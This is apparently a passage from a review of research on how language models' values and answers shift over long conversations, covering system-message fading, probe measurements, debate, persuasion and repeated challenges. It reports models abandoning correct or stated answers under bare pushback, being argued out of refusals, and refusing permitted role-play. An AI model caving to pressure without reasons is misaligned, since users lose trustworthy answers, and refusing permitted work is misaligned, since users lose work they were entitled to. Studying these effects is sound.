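In their *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) respond that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and had explicitly denied that the results indicate sentience. They also present new data that they believe invalidate the critics' evidence.

Even if the effect of choice is real, a model doesn't need a self to show it. In human writing, an essay that someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinion than one they were told to write. A model that has learned this will predict a higher rating of Putin after a pro-Putin essay that was freely chosen than after one that was assigned, just as the forum model predicts a second "yes" after the first.

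### Commitment or imitation

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a drive for self-consistency, because the effect depended on whether the answer was attributed to the model itself or to another model. Their experiment rules out the simplest kind of imitation, in which a model repeats whatever answer is in front of it, but not a subtler kind. People defend their own claims more than other people's, so a model that imitates dialogue well should also stick to an answer more when it is attributed to itself than when it is attributed to another model.

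Authorship was decisive for Gemma's answers about latitude but apparently not for GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, perhaps because the earlier text was a single letter in the first case and an essay in the second. A letter gives no reason for an answer, so it can influence the next one mainly by showing what the speaker has said. An essay contains arguments and loaded descriptions that can affect a rating whoever wrote them. When a model explains its answer to a value question at length, both effects may be present, and a test that hides only the final rating would leave the explanation visible.

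A model's earlier answer can affect its later answers only through text that remains in the context, whereas a person's commitment would usually survive forgetting the exact words. Removing that text leaves the leaning the model had before it answered, which Kumaran and colleagues measured by replacing the answer with "xx". Self-consistency is therefore easier to study in models than in people, who can't be made to forget an answer on request.

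To apply the same method to a value questionnaire, an evaluator would ask an item, continue the conversation, and ask the item again with the first rating and its explanation either visible or hidden. Forking the conversation would not be enough, because every copy would start with the replies the model wrote in the shared chat, including any opinions they expressed.

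## System instructions and user pressure over many turns

A shared chat can also contain instructions about values. A bank's system message might tell a model to stress financial safety, and a customer might then ask the model to be bolder. Such instructions can keep an answer from changing or cause it to change, even if the model would still give its usual answer without them.

### Which instructions take precedence

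OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the instruction hierarchy assigns a level of authority to each of the company's own policies, as well as to the messages in a conversation. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Rules at the root and system levels are mostly prohibitions, and neither developers nor users can override them. Defaults at the user and guideline levels apply only until someone asks for something else. For example, a model should not help a user make a bomb, but it should generally make fun of her if she asks, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse.

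Under these rules, users can probably adjust most of what a value questionnaire asks about. For example, asking for advice that puts tradition ahead of novelty breaks no obvious prohibition, although a developer's instruction might rule it out. The rules also change. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, reorganising it around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care), adding guidance on memory and personalisation, and changing some defaults. Whether a user can shift a particular answer may therefore depend on which edition was in force when OpenAI trained the model.

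Models learn the ranking from training examples in which instructions conflict. Nothing in the software forces a model to obey the system message, so how reliably it follows the ranking depends on how well it has learned it.

Models also differ in which requests they accept. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, in fresh conversations, to answer as someone who strongly rejects a given value. In one example, the character did not care about people close to them and had to choose between a luxury and a donation to charity. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 played the role and kept the money, Claude 4 Sonnet refused, and Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. In general, Claude and Phi-4 were hard to steer away from caring about others, but Claude refused much more often. Refusing a role, like playing it weakly, can therefore make a model's score look stable.

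### One default behind different results

Suppose a model rates questionnaire items on security at 4.0 on average without instructions. The invented figures below show its average ratings with and without two instructions.

| | No request from the user | User asks it to value adventure over safety |
|---|---|---|
| No developer instruction | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Developer tells it to stress safety | 5.2 | 5.0 |

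Two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model with the same default of 4.0. One who uses the developer's product will see the rating barely move when the user makes the request, and may conclude that the model has firm values. This test mainly measures how well the model sticks to the developer's instruction. A tester who uses the model without that instruction will see the rating drop by 1.5 points and may conclude that the model's values are easy to change, when the test has mainly measured how readily it grants a permitted request.

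Single-turn tests with a system message, such as *AuAu*, have the same problem. In a long conversation, the tester also has to know whether the instruction has the same effect at the tenth turn as at the first.

### An experiment with opposing pressures

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote ten scenarios about decisions in which two values conflict. Five set self-direction against security, for example in deciding whether to leave a stable job for more independent but less predictable work. The other five set universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power, for example in deciding whether to spend a budget on one's own department or on something that benefits the whole organisation.

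Each conversation lasted ten turns. The researchers wrote the first user message for each scenario, and a separate model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the remaining user messages. In some conversations, they told the user model to favour one of the two values. In some of these, they also steered the assistant toward either the same value or the other.

They used four methods to steer the assistant:

- A system message told it to emphasise the chosen value.
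- Another model checked each reply for signs of drifting toward the opposite value, and a reminder followed if it found any.
- The researchers changed the assistant's activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They took the difference between the average activations for texts that expressed one value and for texts that expressed the other, and added a multiple of it while the assistant wrote.
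- They did the same, but added less when the activations already pointed in the desired direction.

Counting the conversations without steering, there were 570 combinations of model, scenario, condition and method. The researchers ran each one five times.

### Measuring values with a probe

Liscio and colleagues measured values with a linear probe rather than a questionnaire. The probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into ten scores, one for each value in the older version of Schwartz's theory. They trained it on about 67,000 short texts labeled with the values they express. After each reply, the researchers had the assistant model reprocess the whole conversation without steering, then applied the probe to its activations at the end of the text.

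For each value, they subtracted the probe's average score on the training texts and divided by the standard deviation. The result for turn t is z(t). They then took the difference between the two values in the scenario, which they call relative alignment:

Aₜ = z(t) for value a − z(t) for value b

Here, a is the value that the models favoured without steering, and b is the other one. If a reply scores 1.2 for self-direction and 0.4 for security, Aₜ is 0.8. Two further measures summarise a conversation of ten turns:

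temporal effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₁₀) / 10

net drift = A₁₀ − A₁

The temporal effect is the average position over the conversation, and the net drift is the change from the first reply to the last. A conversation can have a positive temporal effect and a negative net drift if it starts far on a's side and then moves toward b.

In one unsteered conversation about leaving a job, Llama 70B began with a balanced reply that scored 0.02. By the seventh turn, it was comparing "the stress of stagnation" with the stress of uncertainty, and its score had risen to 1.38. When the user worried about an empty bank account at the tenth turn, the model suggested setting a financial minimum, and the score fell to −0.22.

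The probe is only moderately accurate. If one text expresses a value and another does not, the probe gives the first a higher score about 83% of the time (its AUROC is 0.82–0.84, where 0.5 is chance). Its scores for how strongly a text expresses a value had a rank correlation with the labels of about 0.76 for security, but only 0.24–0.30 for power. The researchers used the same texts to choose which layer of each model to probe and to calculate these figures, so the true accuracy may be slightly lower.

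### Which side prevailed

On average across unsteered conversations, all three models favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant's score tended to move towards it. A user who favoured power could bring the temporal effect below zero, but one who favoured security could not.

Steering the assistant in the same direction as the user added little for Qwen and Llama 8B. For Llama 70B, a system message had a clearer effect of its own.

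When the assistant and the user pushed for opposing values, the temporal effect was toward the value the model favoured in 39 of 48 cases (three models, two pairs of values, two directions and four methods). This was usually the result whether the assistant or the user pushed for that value. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's leaning decides which side prevails.

That conclusion needs some care, because the model already leans toward the favoured value before any pressure is applied. Suppose a model scores 0.8 without steering, a system message adds 0.5, and the user's pressure subtracts 1.0. The result is still positive, at 0.3, so it counts as a win for the system message even though the user's pressure had twice the effect. The 39 cases show that a model under opposing pressures usually stays on the side it already favoured, but they don't show which pressure was stronger.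 The 48 cases also share models and scenarios, so they are not 48 independent pieces of evidence.

The result is not a clean test of the instruction hierarchy either. A model that always put the system message first would have followed it in both directions, but the simulated user mostly described worries and hopes and didn't order the assistant to change its priorities. A model told to emphasise security can discuss a user's wish for freedom without disobeying. In half of the cases, there was no system message to obey because the researchers steered the assistant through its activations.

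### How early effects fade

The averages don't show how much scores changed within conversations. In one condition, a system message told the assistant to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen scored 2.10 on its first reply, then between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on, so the first reply accounts for roughly half of the temporal effect. Llama 70B fell more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Scoring only the first reply would have made the system message look most effective for Qwen, even though Qwen lost most of its initial score by the second turn.

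An effect could fade even when the system message and the user favoured the same value. When both favoured power, Llama 8B's responses moved toward power for three or four turns, then moved back and leaned toward universalism by the seventh.

Not all of this drift is the fading of an instruction, because scores also drift without one. In unsteered conversations about self-direction and security, Qwen had a net drift of −0.87. The published figures allow a correction for this. For each condition with a system message, there is another with the same kind of user but no system message, so

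change in the message's effect = net drift with the message − net drift without it

When both sides pushed Llama 8B toward power, its net drift was +1.15 with the system message and +0.18 without it. The difference, 0.97, is how much the message's push toward power weakened between the first turn and the tenth. The table shows this decrease for each condition, averaged over the three models and both pairs of values.

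| Value in the system message | Value the user pushes for | Loss of effect, system message only | Loss of effect, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the model | The same | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Favoured by the model | The opposite | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Not favoured | The same | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Not favoured | The opposite | 0.68 | 0.03 |

A system message lost more of its effect when it opposed the model's leaning. Without reminders, this loss appeared in all 12 comparisons for the value the model did not favour, but in only seven of 12 for the favoured one. This supports Liscio and colleagues' conclusion better than the count of 39 does, because it doesn't give the favoured value a head start. Still, messages favouring a value that already scored highly may have had less effect to lose, and the table has no margins of error.

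The system message lost more of its effect when the user agreed with it, because a user who keeps talking about security will move the assistant toward security anyway. By the tenth turn, the system message has little left to add, so the loss of effect in this case doesn't mean that the assistant stopped emphasising the value.

Changing the activations led to less reversal in the scores, but it often made the model's replies incoherent. In some conditions the assistant repeated the same few words until it reached the length limit. When the researchers steered Llama 8B toward security in this way, another model's rating of its coherence fell from about 93 out of 100 to 28. Repetitive text also produces nearly constant probe scores, which could be mistaken for stable values.

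### What a probe score leaves out

In one such conversation, the researchers steered Llama 70B toward security. By the fifth turn, its reply had turned into endless repetition of "lack of". The probe scored this reply +0.87 on the side of self-direction, the same as the first reply, which was a sensible list of considerations. In five of the 48 opposing cases, the average coherence rating was below 60, so the side on which a score falls means little.

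The probe can also give misleading scores for fluent text. It reads the model's activations after the model has processed the whole conversation, including the user's messages. When the user talks a lot about security, the activations may reflect that topic even if the assistant has not endorsed security as a value. Part of the user's apparent influence on the assistant may therefore be the probe detecting the user's own words. Liscio and colleagues trained the probe on separate short texts and did not check its conversation scores against human judgments, so the size of this effect is unknown.

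A score of zero means that the difference between two values is the same as in the average training text, so it is not a natural midpoint between them. With a different collection of texts, the zero point would shift, and some of the 48 cases could move to the other side of zero. Net drift does not have this problem, because it compares two scores from the same scale. But neither measure shows whether a change comes from one value rising or the other falling.

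### One instruction and a hundred turns

Kim and colleagues followed the effect of an instruction for much longer. In the first turn, they told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B to answer as someone who strongly values or strongly rejects benevolence, Schwartz's term for concern for the welfare of people close to oneself. The models then answered 100 questions from a value questionnaire in one conversation, with no reminder of the instruction. The researchers shuffled the questions and ran the conversation 50 times for each condition.

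To score a reply, the researchers had a model rank it among five texts whose support for benevolence they had already estimated, and repeated this with three sets of texts. The scale runs from −10 for strong opposition to +10 for strong support. People who compared pairs of texts agreed with the scores about 85% of the time. Unlike a probe, this method evaluates the reply's content. Gemma 3, one of the two tested models, was also the judge in the main experiments, so the scores might favour its own way of expressing a value.

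Under both instructions, the average score moved gradually toward neutral over the 100 turns, slightly faster when the model was told to reject benevolence. The questions were in random order, so the change must come from the growing conversation rather than from systematic differences between earlier and later questions.

It is harder to tell whether the scores were returning to the models' default or showing a general loss of any value. Kim and colleagues describe no comparison in which the same models answered 100 questions without an instruction. In their single-turn tests, default answers to questions unrelated to a value were close to neutral, so the two could look the same. The instruction to reject benevolence decayed faster, which would fit a default slightly in favour of benevolence, just as system messages lost more of their effect when they went against a model's leaning. But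 the difference was small, and the test covered only one value.

### Why instructions fade

One possible cause is distance, the amount of text between the instruction and the current reply. Another is dilution, the shrinking share of the context that the instruction takes up. A 50-token instruction is 10% of a 500-token conversation but 0.1% of a 50,000-token one. Distance and dilution usually increase together, but a long document placed before the instruction would dilute it without moving it further from the reply.

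The model's own replies may also matter. At first, they should slow the decay, since a model that has given several kind answers has a pattern to continue. But each reply may express the value a little less strongly than the last, and the next then follows the weaker example. If every reply keeps 98% of the strength of the one before, the effect after n turns is 0.98ⁿ of its initial strength, or about 67% after 20 turns and 13% after 100. A model can therefore be very consistent from one reply to the next and still lose most of the effect over a long conversation.

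The 100-turn test can't distinguish these explanations because, with every turn, the instruction was further back, took up a smaller share of the context, and had more of the model's answers after it. The same is true of the longer chats with Mixtral's characters.

Some evidence suggests that the added text can be enough by itself. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, technical text weakened the effect of a user's profile, even though the model had no earlier answers about the user to follow. However, the experiment did not separate the effects of distance and dilution, and a profile is information rather than an instruction.

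Liscio and colleagues' results with reminders are consistent with this. For values that a model did not favour, reminders reduced the average loss of effect from 0.78 to 0.28. A reminder repeats the instruction close to the next reply and increases the instruction's share of the context. But it also describes how the model has drifted, which may work better than repeating the original words. Reminders did little when the system message and the user both pushed for security, where the average loss was 0.88 with reminders and 1.04 without them.

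Conversation length can't explain every change. Qwen's score fell from 2.10 to below 0.5 after a single turn, when the system message was still close by and made up much of the text. At that point, the simulated user began to push for security, and the question was no longer a simple request to choose between two options. Qwen's strongest expression of self-direction also came in the first reply in the unsteered conversations. The apparent fading of the instruction may therefore partly reflect a difference between how a model answers an opening question and how it continues a discussion.

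### Leanings and recommendations

If value inertia extends to conversations, a model should tend to return to its usual priorities even when instructions and users oppose them. The results of Liscio and colleagues mostly fit this prediction. But they measured each model's usual leaning in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, so their experiment doesn't show that scores from first replies would predict behavior later in a conversation. Qwen's leaning was unusually strong in its first replies, which suggests that testing only first replies could exaggerate a leaning.

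Lee and colleagues found the most inertia on harm and fairness, which are close to universalism, but in the conversations, users could push models from universalism toward power more easily than from self-direction toward security. This may be because the scenarios gave respectable reasons for choosing power, such as responsibility for one's team, or because the probe measures power poorly. Lee and colleagues also tested different models, and preferring fairness on a questionnaire isn't the same as preferring universalism over power in a decision at work.

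Most importantly, none of these scores measures what the assistant advised. In one conversation with Llama 70B, the user wondered about moving to part-time or contract work with her current employer, so that she could try out independence without losing all her security. The assistant endorsed this compromise, and its reply scored 1.38 on the side of self-direction. A user deciding whether to quit her job needs a recommendation, and an assistant can praise freedom but still advise her to stay. Liscio and colleagues did not measure how often the assistant recommended each option, so it is unknown whether the drift in their scores would have changed anyone's decision.

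## Arguments and feedback loops

The simulated users in those conversations described their worries but seldom disputed what the assistant had said, though real users sometimes argue. Lee and colleagues include two kinds of loop in their list of what a conversation adds. In argumentation loops, another party repeatedly responds to the model's position, and in feedback loops, a model's output changes its later input.

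### What a challenge tells a model

Suppose a model has told a user that he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding for a work trip. He might reply "Are you sure?", which contains no argument. He might say that his brother disagrees, which gives the model another opinion but no reason for it. Or he might explain that his sister moved the date after he had signed the contract for the trip. If the model changes its verdict after hearing about the contract, it may be judging well, and a model that never changed its mind would be a poor adviser. Whether a change of verdict is a fault therefore depends on what prompted it.

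Even a challenge without an argument can give a model some reason to reconsider, because the model has learned from human dialogue, and people tend to ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake. Disagreement is also evidence if the other person is usually right. For questions about latitude, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how far a model's confidence should fall when an adviser of known accuracy disagreed. A brother's opinion about a wedding has no such accuracy figure, so it is much harder to say how much a model should change its view on a question of values.

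### Challenges without reasons

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash with challenges that gave no argument. They asked a multiple-choice question and then sent the same follow-up nine times: "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On 2,985 mathematics problems, Gemini's share of correct answers fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% under "Think again", and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 31.5% to 19.1% under "You are wrong".

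The researchers also repeated 500 of the problems to Gemini without any challenge. Its accuracy changed by at most 2.8 percentage points, so the challenge seems to have caused most of the decline. Some changes may not affect accuracy, though, because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right.

On a set of very hard questions, where GPT-4.1-nano initially answered only about 10% correctly, the same challenges raised its accuracy by about two percentage points. He and colleagues suggest that random switching could explain this, since a model that is nearly always wrong will rarely replace a correct answer when it switches.

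They also used opinion survey questions, which have no right answer, and counted the model's first answer as correct. The score fell here too, but it starts at 100% and any changed answer lowers it, so the fall doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

### Ten rounds of argument

Geng and colleagues tested models against an opponent that made arguments. They asked a model for its position in a fresh conversation, had it complete a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the same question with that text still in the context.

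In the debate task, two models from different companies started with opposing views and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion task, only one model tried to change the other's mind, using a single technique over ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse, each run three times. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether to let artists hold a performance with loudspeakers and projections when a backlog has delayed two of their permits.

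The researchers measured stated belief by making the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a role, such as city official, and asked what it would decide. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two statements the decision fitted. The table shows how often the answer changed when the persuader relied on facts and research.

| Model (2025) | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Persuasion: stated belief | Persuasion: behaviour |
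|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

Facts changed GPT-5's stated belief most often. The other four techniques (appeals to values, social norms, empathy and respected figures) changed it in 61–66% of cases. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, however, appeals to values moved GPT-5 furthest from its first position, by an average of 35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for facts.

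Claude changed its decisions more often than its stated beliefs, while GPT-5 did the opposite. When the researchers varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds for these two models, stated beliefs shifted early, but decisions kept changing as the conversation went on. The measure of behaviour is rather coarse, because the judge had to assign every decision to one of two statements, even though the city official could also tell the artists to scale down the performance. A small change in a compromise could therefore count as a reversal.

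### How many answers would have changed anyway

These percentages compare each later answer with the first one. They are not net of the changes that would occur if the researchers simply asked the same question again in a fresh conversation. If a model chooses the supporting statement with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

For p = 0.85, this is about 25%, roughly how often Claude and GPT-OSS changed their stated beliefs in debate, so random variation could in principle account for all of their changes. The highest possible value is 50%, at p = 0.5, so GPT-5's rates of 54.7% and 72.7% are harder to explain by random variation.

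The 72.7% figure could be inflated, however, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the models had disagreed. Suppose a model says yes to a question 80% of the time but happened to say no when the researchers were selecting questions. If they also used that answer as the starting point, a second answer would differ from it 80% of the time without any argument. This effect can hardly account for 72.7% over a whole set of questions.

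The results for GPT-OSS are a further hint that arguments are not the whole explanation. GPT-OSS changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its answers under each of the five techniques, a difference of about three answers in 180. If the content of the arguments mattered much, some techniques would probably have worked better than others. GPT-OSS may have been reacting to the disagreement itself, or its answers may simply have varied.

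Some of GPT-5's changes may have been improvements. Half of the questions were requests that one model would refuse, and Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused them and tended to persuade the other model that they could be harmful. In the published table, a shift counts the same whether GPT-5 gave in to a good reason for caution or to a bad argument about a moral dilemma.

### Reading without an opponent

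For the reading task, Geng and colleagues asked each model about 51 political topics before and after it read a long text (up to 80,000 words) by or about a political or historical figure. Half of the texts leaned conservative and half progressive. Stated positions changed in 6.7% of cases for GPT-OSS, 12–18% for DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 27.2% for Grok 4. When the models researched the same material on the web instead, the rates were only 1.7–10.8%, perhaps because they read short excerpts and summaries.

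Behaviour changed in 9–26% of cases after reading. This measure was closer to real action than the question to the city official. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and used software tools to approve or refuse an applicant.

The direction of the changes gives a rough idea of how much was random. After conservative texts, GPT-5's share of conservative answers rose by 7.2 points, and after progressive texts it fell by 1.4. On average, its answers therefore moved 4.3 points toward the text. Since 13.5% of answers changed in total, about 8.9% must have moved toward the text and 4.6% away from it:

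8.9 + 4.6 = 13.5 and 8.9 − 4.6 = 4.3

Random variation should produce about as many changes toward the text as away from it, so around 9 of the 13.5 points could be variation unrelated to the text. The same calculation for Grok 4 gives about 18% toward and 9% away. Some changes away from the text may have been reactions against it, but the net figures indicate its influence better than the totals.

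Even the net influence may have little to do with arguments. In a smaller test with ten topics, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each topic from the texts. After reading the shortened conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answers in 83–90% of cases, compared with 90% for the complete texts. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its content on the topic. If so, the effect of reading a political book is more like the effect of an earlier conversation's subject than like persuasion.

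### Answering at once or in turn

An opponent's influence also depends on when the model hears from it. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They picked the dilemmas on which commenters disagreed most. A model could blame the post's writer, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change theirs just to reach agreement.

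In the simultaneous version, each model gave a verdict and an explanation before seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again. In the sequential version, the second model read the first model's response before giving its own verdict.

The revision rates given earlier, 0.6–3.1% for GPT-4.1 and 28–41% for Claude and Gemini, are for simultaneous debates. They include dilemmas on which the two models agreed immediately and so had nothing to revise. Counting only the dilemmas on which the models initially disagreed raises GPT-4.1's rate to about 9% with Claude and 1% with Gemini, and the other two models' rates to 71–89%. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the other two is therefore wider than in the published rates.

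GPT-4.1 no longer looked firm when the models answered in turn. When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, without seeing each other's verdicts, they agreed in the first round in 66% of dilemmas. They agreed in nearly 90% when Claude went first but in only 40% when GPT-4.1 did, so Claude seems to have sometimes disagreed because it had read GPT-4.1's answer. Gemini behaved like GPT-4.1 and agreed with whichever model had gone first about 90% of the time.

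A tester who used only the simultaneous version would conclude that GPT-4.1 holds its moral judgments firmly, while one who used only the sequential version would conclude that it adopts other people's. GPT-4.1 read explanations from the same partners in both versions. The main difference was whether it had already given its own verdict.

### Verdict inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate these two influences. For each verdict v that a language model could give in a round, it calculates a score:

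score(v) = model's general preference for v + dilemma's general tendency toward v + α × (1 if the model gave v in the previous round, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (number of times others gave v in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (number of times others have given v in this round)

A higher score makes a verdict more likely. The number α is the model's verdict inertia, and γ₁ and γ₂ are its conformity to earlier and current verdicts. Raising e (about 2.72) to the power of one of these numbers gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a verdict. A factor of 1 means no effect.

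| Model | Own previous verdict | Another's verdict, earlier round | Another's verdict, same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 considers only two verdicts and finds them equally likely. In a simultaneous debate, it picks one and its partner picks the other. In the second round, the probability that it repeats its own verdict is

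8.31 / (8.31 + 1.30) ≈ 0.86

If it instead goes second in a sequential debate, it has no earlier verdict to repeat, and the probability that it agrees with its partner is

9.20 / (9.20 + 1) ≈ 0.90

For Claude, the same calculations give 0.75 and 0.51. Claude therefore revises its own verdict more readily than GPT-4.1 but is practically unaffected by a verdict it reads before giving its own.

α can be high even if earlier verdicts do not influence later ones, although the name "inertia" suggests that they do. The formula includes each model's general preferences and each dilemma's general tendency, but not a particular model's view of a particular dilemma. A model that would give the same verdict on a dilemma in every fresh conversation will also repeat it from round to round, and the formula counts this repetition as verdict inertia. α therefore mixes the kind of stability that interests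 Lee and colleagues with the influence of the transcript.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also gave each model all the dilemmas alone, three times. GPT-4.1's verdict in these fresh conversations differed from its first verdict in the simultaneous debates in 13–15% of dilemmas. When it could see its own verdict and a partner's objections, it changed its verdict in only 1–9% of disagreements. This suggests that some of its firmness in the debates came from seeing its earlier verdict in the transcript. The instructions for the solo runs differed slightly from those for the debates, which may account for part of the 13–15%.

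Debate instructions alone can apparently change a model's verdicts. When Gemini judged the dilemmas by itself, it blamed both sides in about a quarter of them. In the first round of a debate, before it had read anything from its partner, it did so in only 6–7%.

All three models changed their verdicts more often when told to value agreement as much as correctness, and less often when told to convince their opponent. GPT-4.1 remained the firmest in simultaneous debates. However, a model that is firm in one format does not always conform in the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 had slightly more verdict inertia than GPT-4.1 (9.9 on the table's scale), but a partner's verdict in the same round halved the odds that it would give that verdict too.

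It is harder to tell whether a model that changed its verdict had been convinced. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that went from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement. The models may have accepted each other's reasons, but the overlap could also rise without persuasion, because a model that switches for any other reason still has to explain its new verdict, and two explanations of the same verdict will tend to mention the same values.

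The same model can also seem firm or flexible in an argument depending on its persona. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* paired personas that disagreed about who was to blame in a dilemma from a set of 131, and let them argue for up to five rounds. Personas with libertarian politics reached agreement more often, while authoritarian ones took longer and agreed less often. When a debate ended in agreement, personas low in openness or agreeableness were more likely to have kept their original answer. This measure leaves out debates without agreement, so it misses the most stubborn pairs.

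### Two loops that settle

He and colleagues sent the model "Think again" nine times, regardless of how it replied. In a debate, each reply also shapes the opponent's next message, and this feedback loop can amplify or dampen a small change in one answer.

Let D(t) be the distance between a model's answer at turn t and some reference, such as its answer in a fresh conversation. Suppose that 60% of the distance carries over to the next turn and that the conversation adds another 0.2:

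D(t + 1) = 0.6 × D(t) + 0.2

Starting from 0, the distance becomes 0.20, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44. Starting from 1, it becomes 0.80, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.56. Both sequences approach the level at which the distance no longer changes:

D = 0.6 × D + 0.2, so D = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

Each turn closes 40% of the gap to 0.5. The gap shrinks only because the fraction that carries over from one turn to the next, 0.6, is less than 1. If it were 1.1, the gap would grow by a larger amount each turn, without limit.

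The formula shows why a single reminder may not last. If a reminder lowers the distance by 0.2 once, only about 0.016 of that reduction is left five turns later (0.2 × 0.6⁵). But a reminder that lowers the distance by 0.1 at every turn permanently lowers the level from 0.5 to 0.25.

The second example concerns a choice between two answers. Each time someone challenges it, a model that last said A switches to B 10% of the time, and one that last said B switches to A 30% of the time. If a(t) is the share of conversations in which the current answer is A, then

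a(t + 1) = 0.9 × a(t) + 0.3 × (1 − a(t)) = 0.6 × a(t) + 0.3

This has the same form as the first example, and it settles at 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%.

| Challenges so far | Share of A if all begin with A | Share of A if all begin with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 48% |
| 4 | 78% | 65% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% |

After ten challenges, the model's first answer has practically no influence on its final one. The model could choose A in 20% or 95% of fresh conversations and still end at about 75%, because the final figure depends only on how easily the model leaves each answer when challenged.

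Individual conversations can keep changing even when the average is steady. Once the share has reached 75%, 7.5% of conversations still switch from A to B at each turn and another 7.5% switch from B to A. A user who keeps asking will see the model switch about once every seven turns, which a researcher who tracks only the average will miss.

### From the formula to real models

The second example is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. He and his colleagues fitted one to their data, with "right" and "wrong" in place of A and B. They estimated the two switching rates from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. For "Think again" on the mathematics problems, the prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The chain also came close to the observed trend on the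 opinion questions.

Their long-run predictions are less certain. The chain predicts that Gemini's accuracy under "Are you sure?" will eventually fall from 41.4% to 25.8%, but the lowest value in the ten turns they observed was 36.4%. A real model also reads the whole transcript, not just its last answer. It might become less likely to change its answer after defending it five times, or more likely to after five complaints.

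A good fit to the average also doesn't show that every question follows the same chain. A model that never changes its answer on half of the questions and wavers constantly on the other half could produce much the same curve as one that wavers a little on all of them. Lee and colleagues found that answers about harm and fairness were steadier than the rest across personas. If they were also steadier under challenge, a single chain for all five moral concerns would not show the difference.

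Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied loops of the first kind. They measured how far Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B depart from GPT-4.1 when both continue the same conversation. If q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a continuation y, and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

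The measure is 0 if the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns in exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while new messages asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In another, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles at a level that reminders can lower. In the customer task, repeating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence by 6–12%. In some cases the divergence rose again afterwards, which may be because the effect of a single reminder fades.

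Their evidence for a force that pulls the models back is weaker. They fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next,

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

and took a negative b as a sign of such a force. In the worked example, a is 0.2 and b is −0.4, and the level is −a/b = 0.5. But b would also be negative if D were a new random number at every turn. An unusually high number is likely to be followed by a lower one, simply because most numbers are lower, and the slope would then be about −1. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, b was −1.05, which is what we would expect from random variation around a fixed level, with no gradual return.

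For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, each departure from the level would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the divergence would swing more widely each turn. Eight turns provide only seven changes to fit, so neither slope is strong evidence. Reminders also slightly raised the estimated level for the 70B model, from 14.8 to 15.7.

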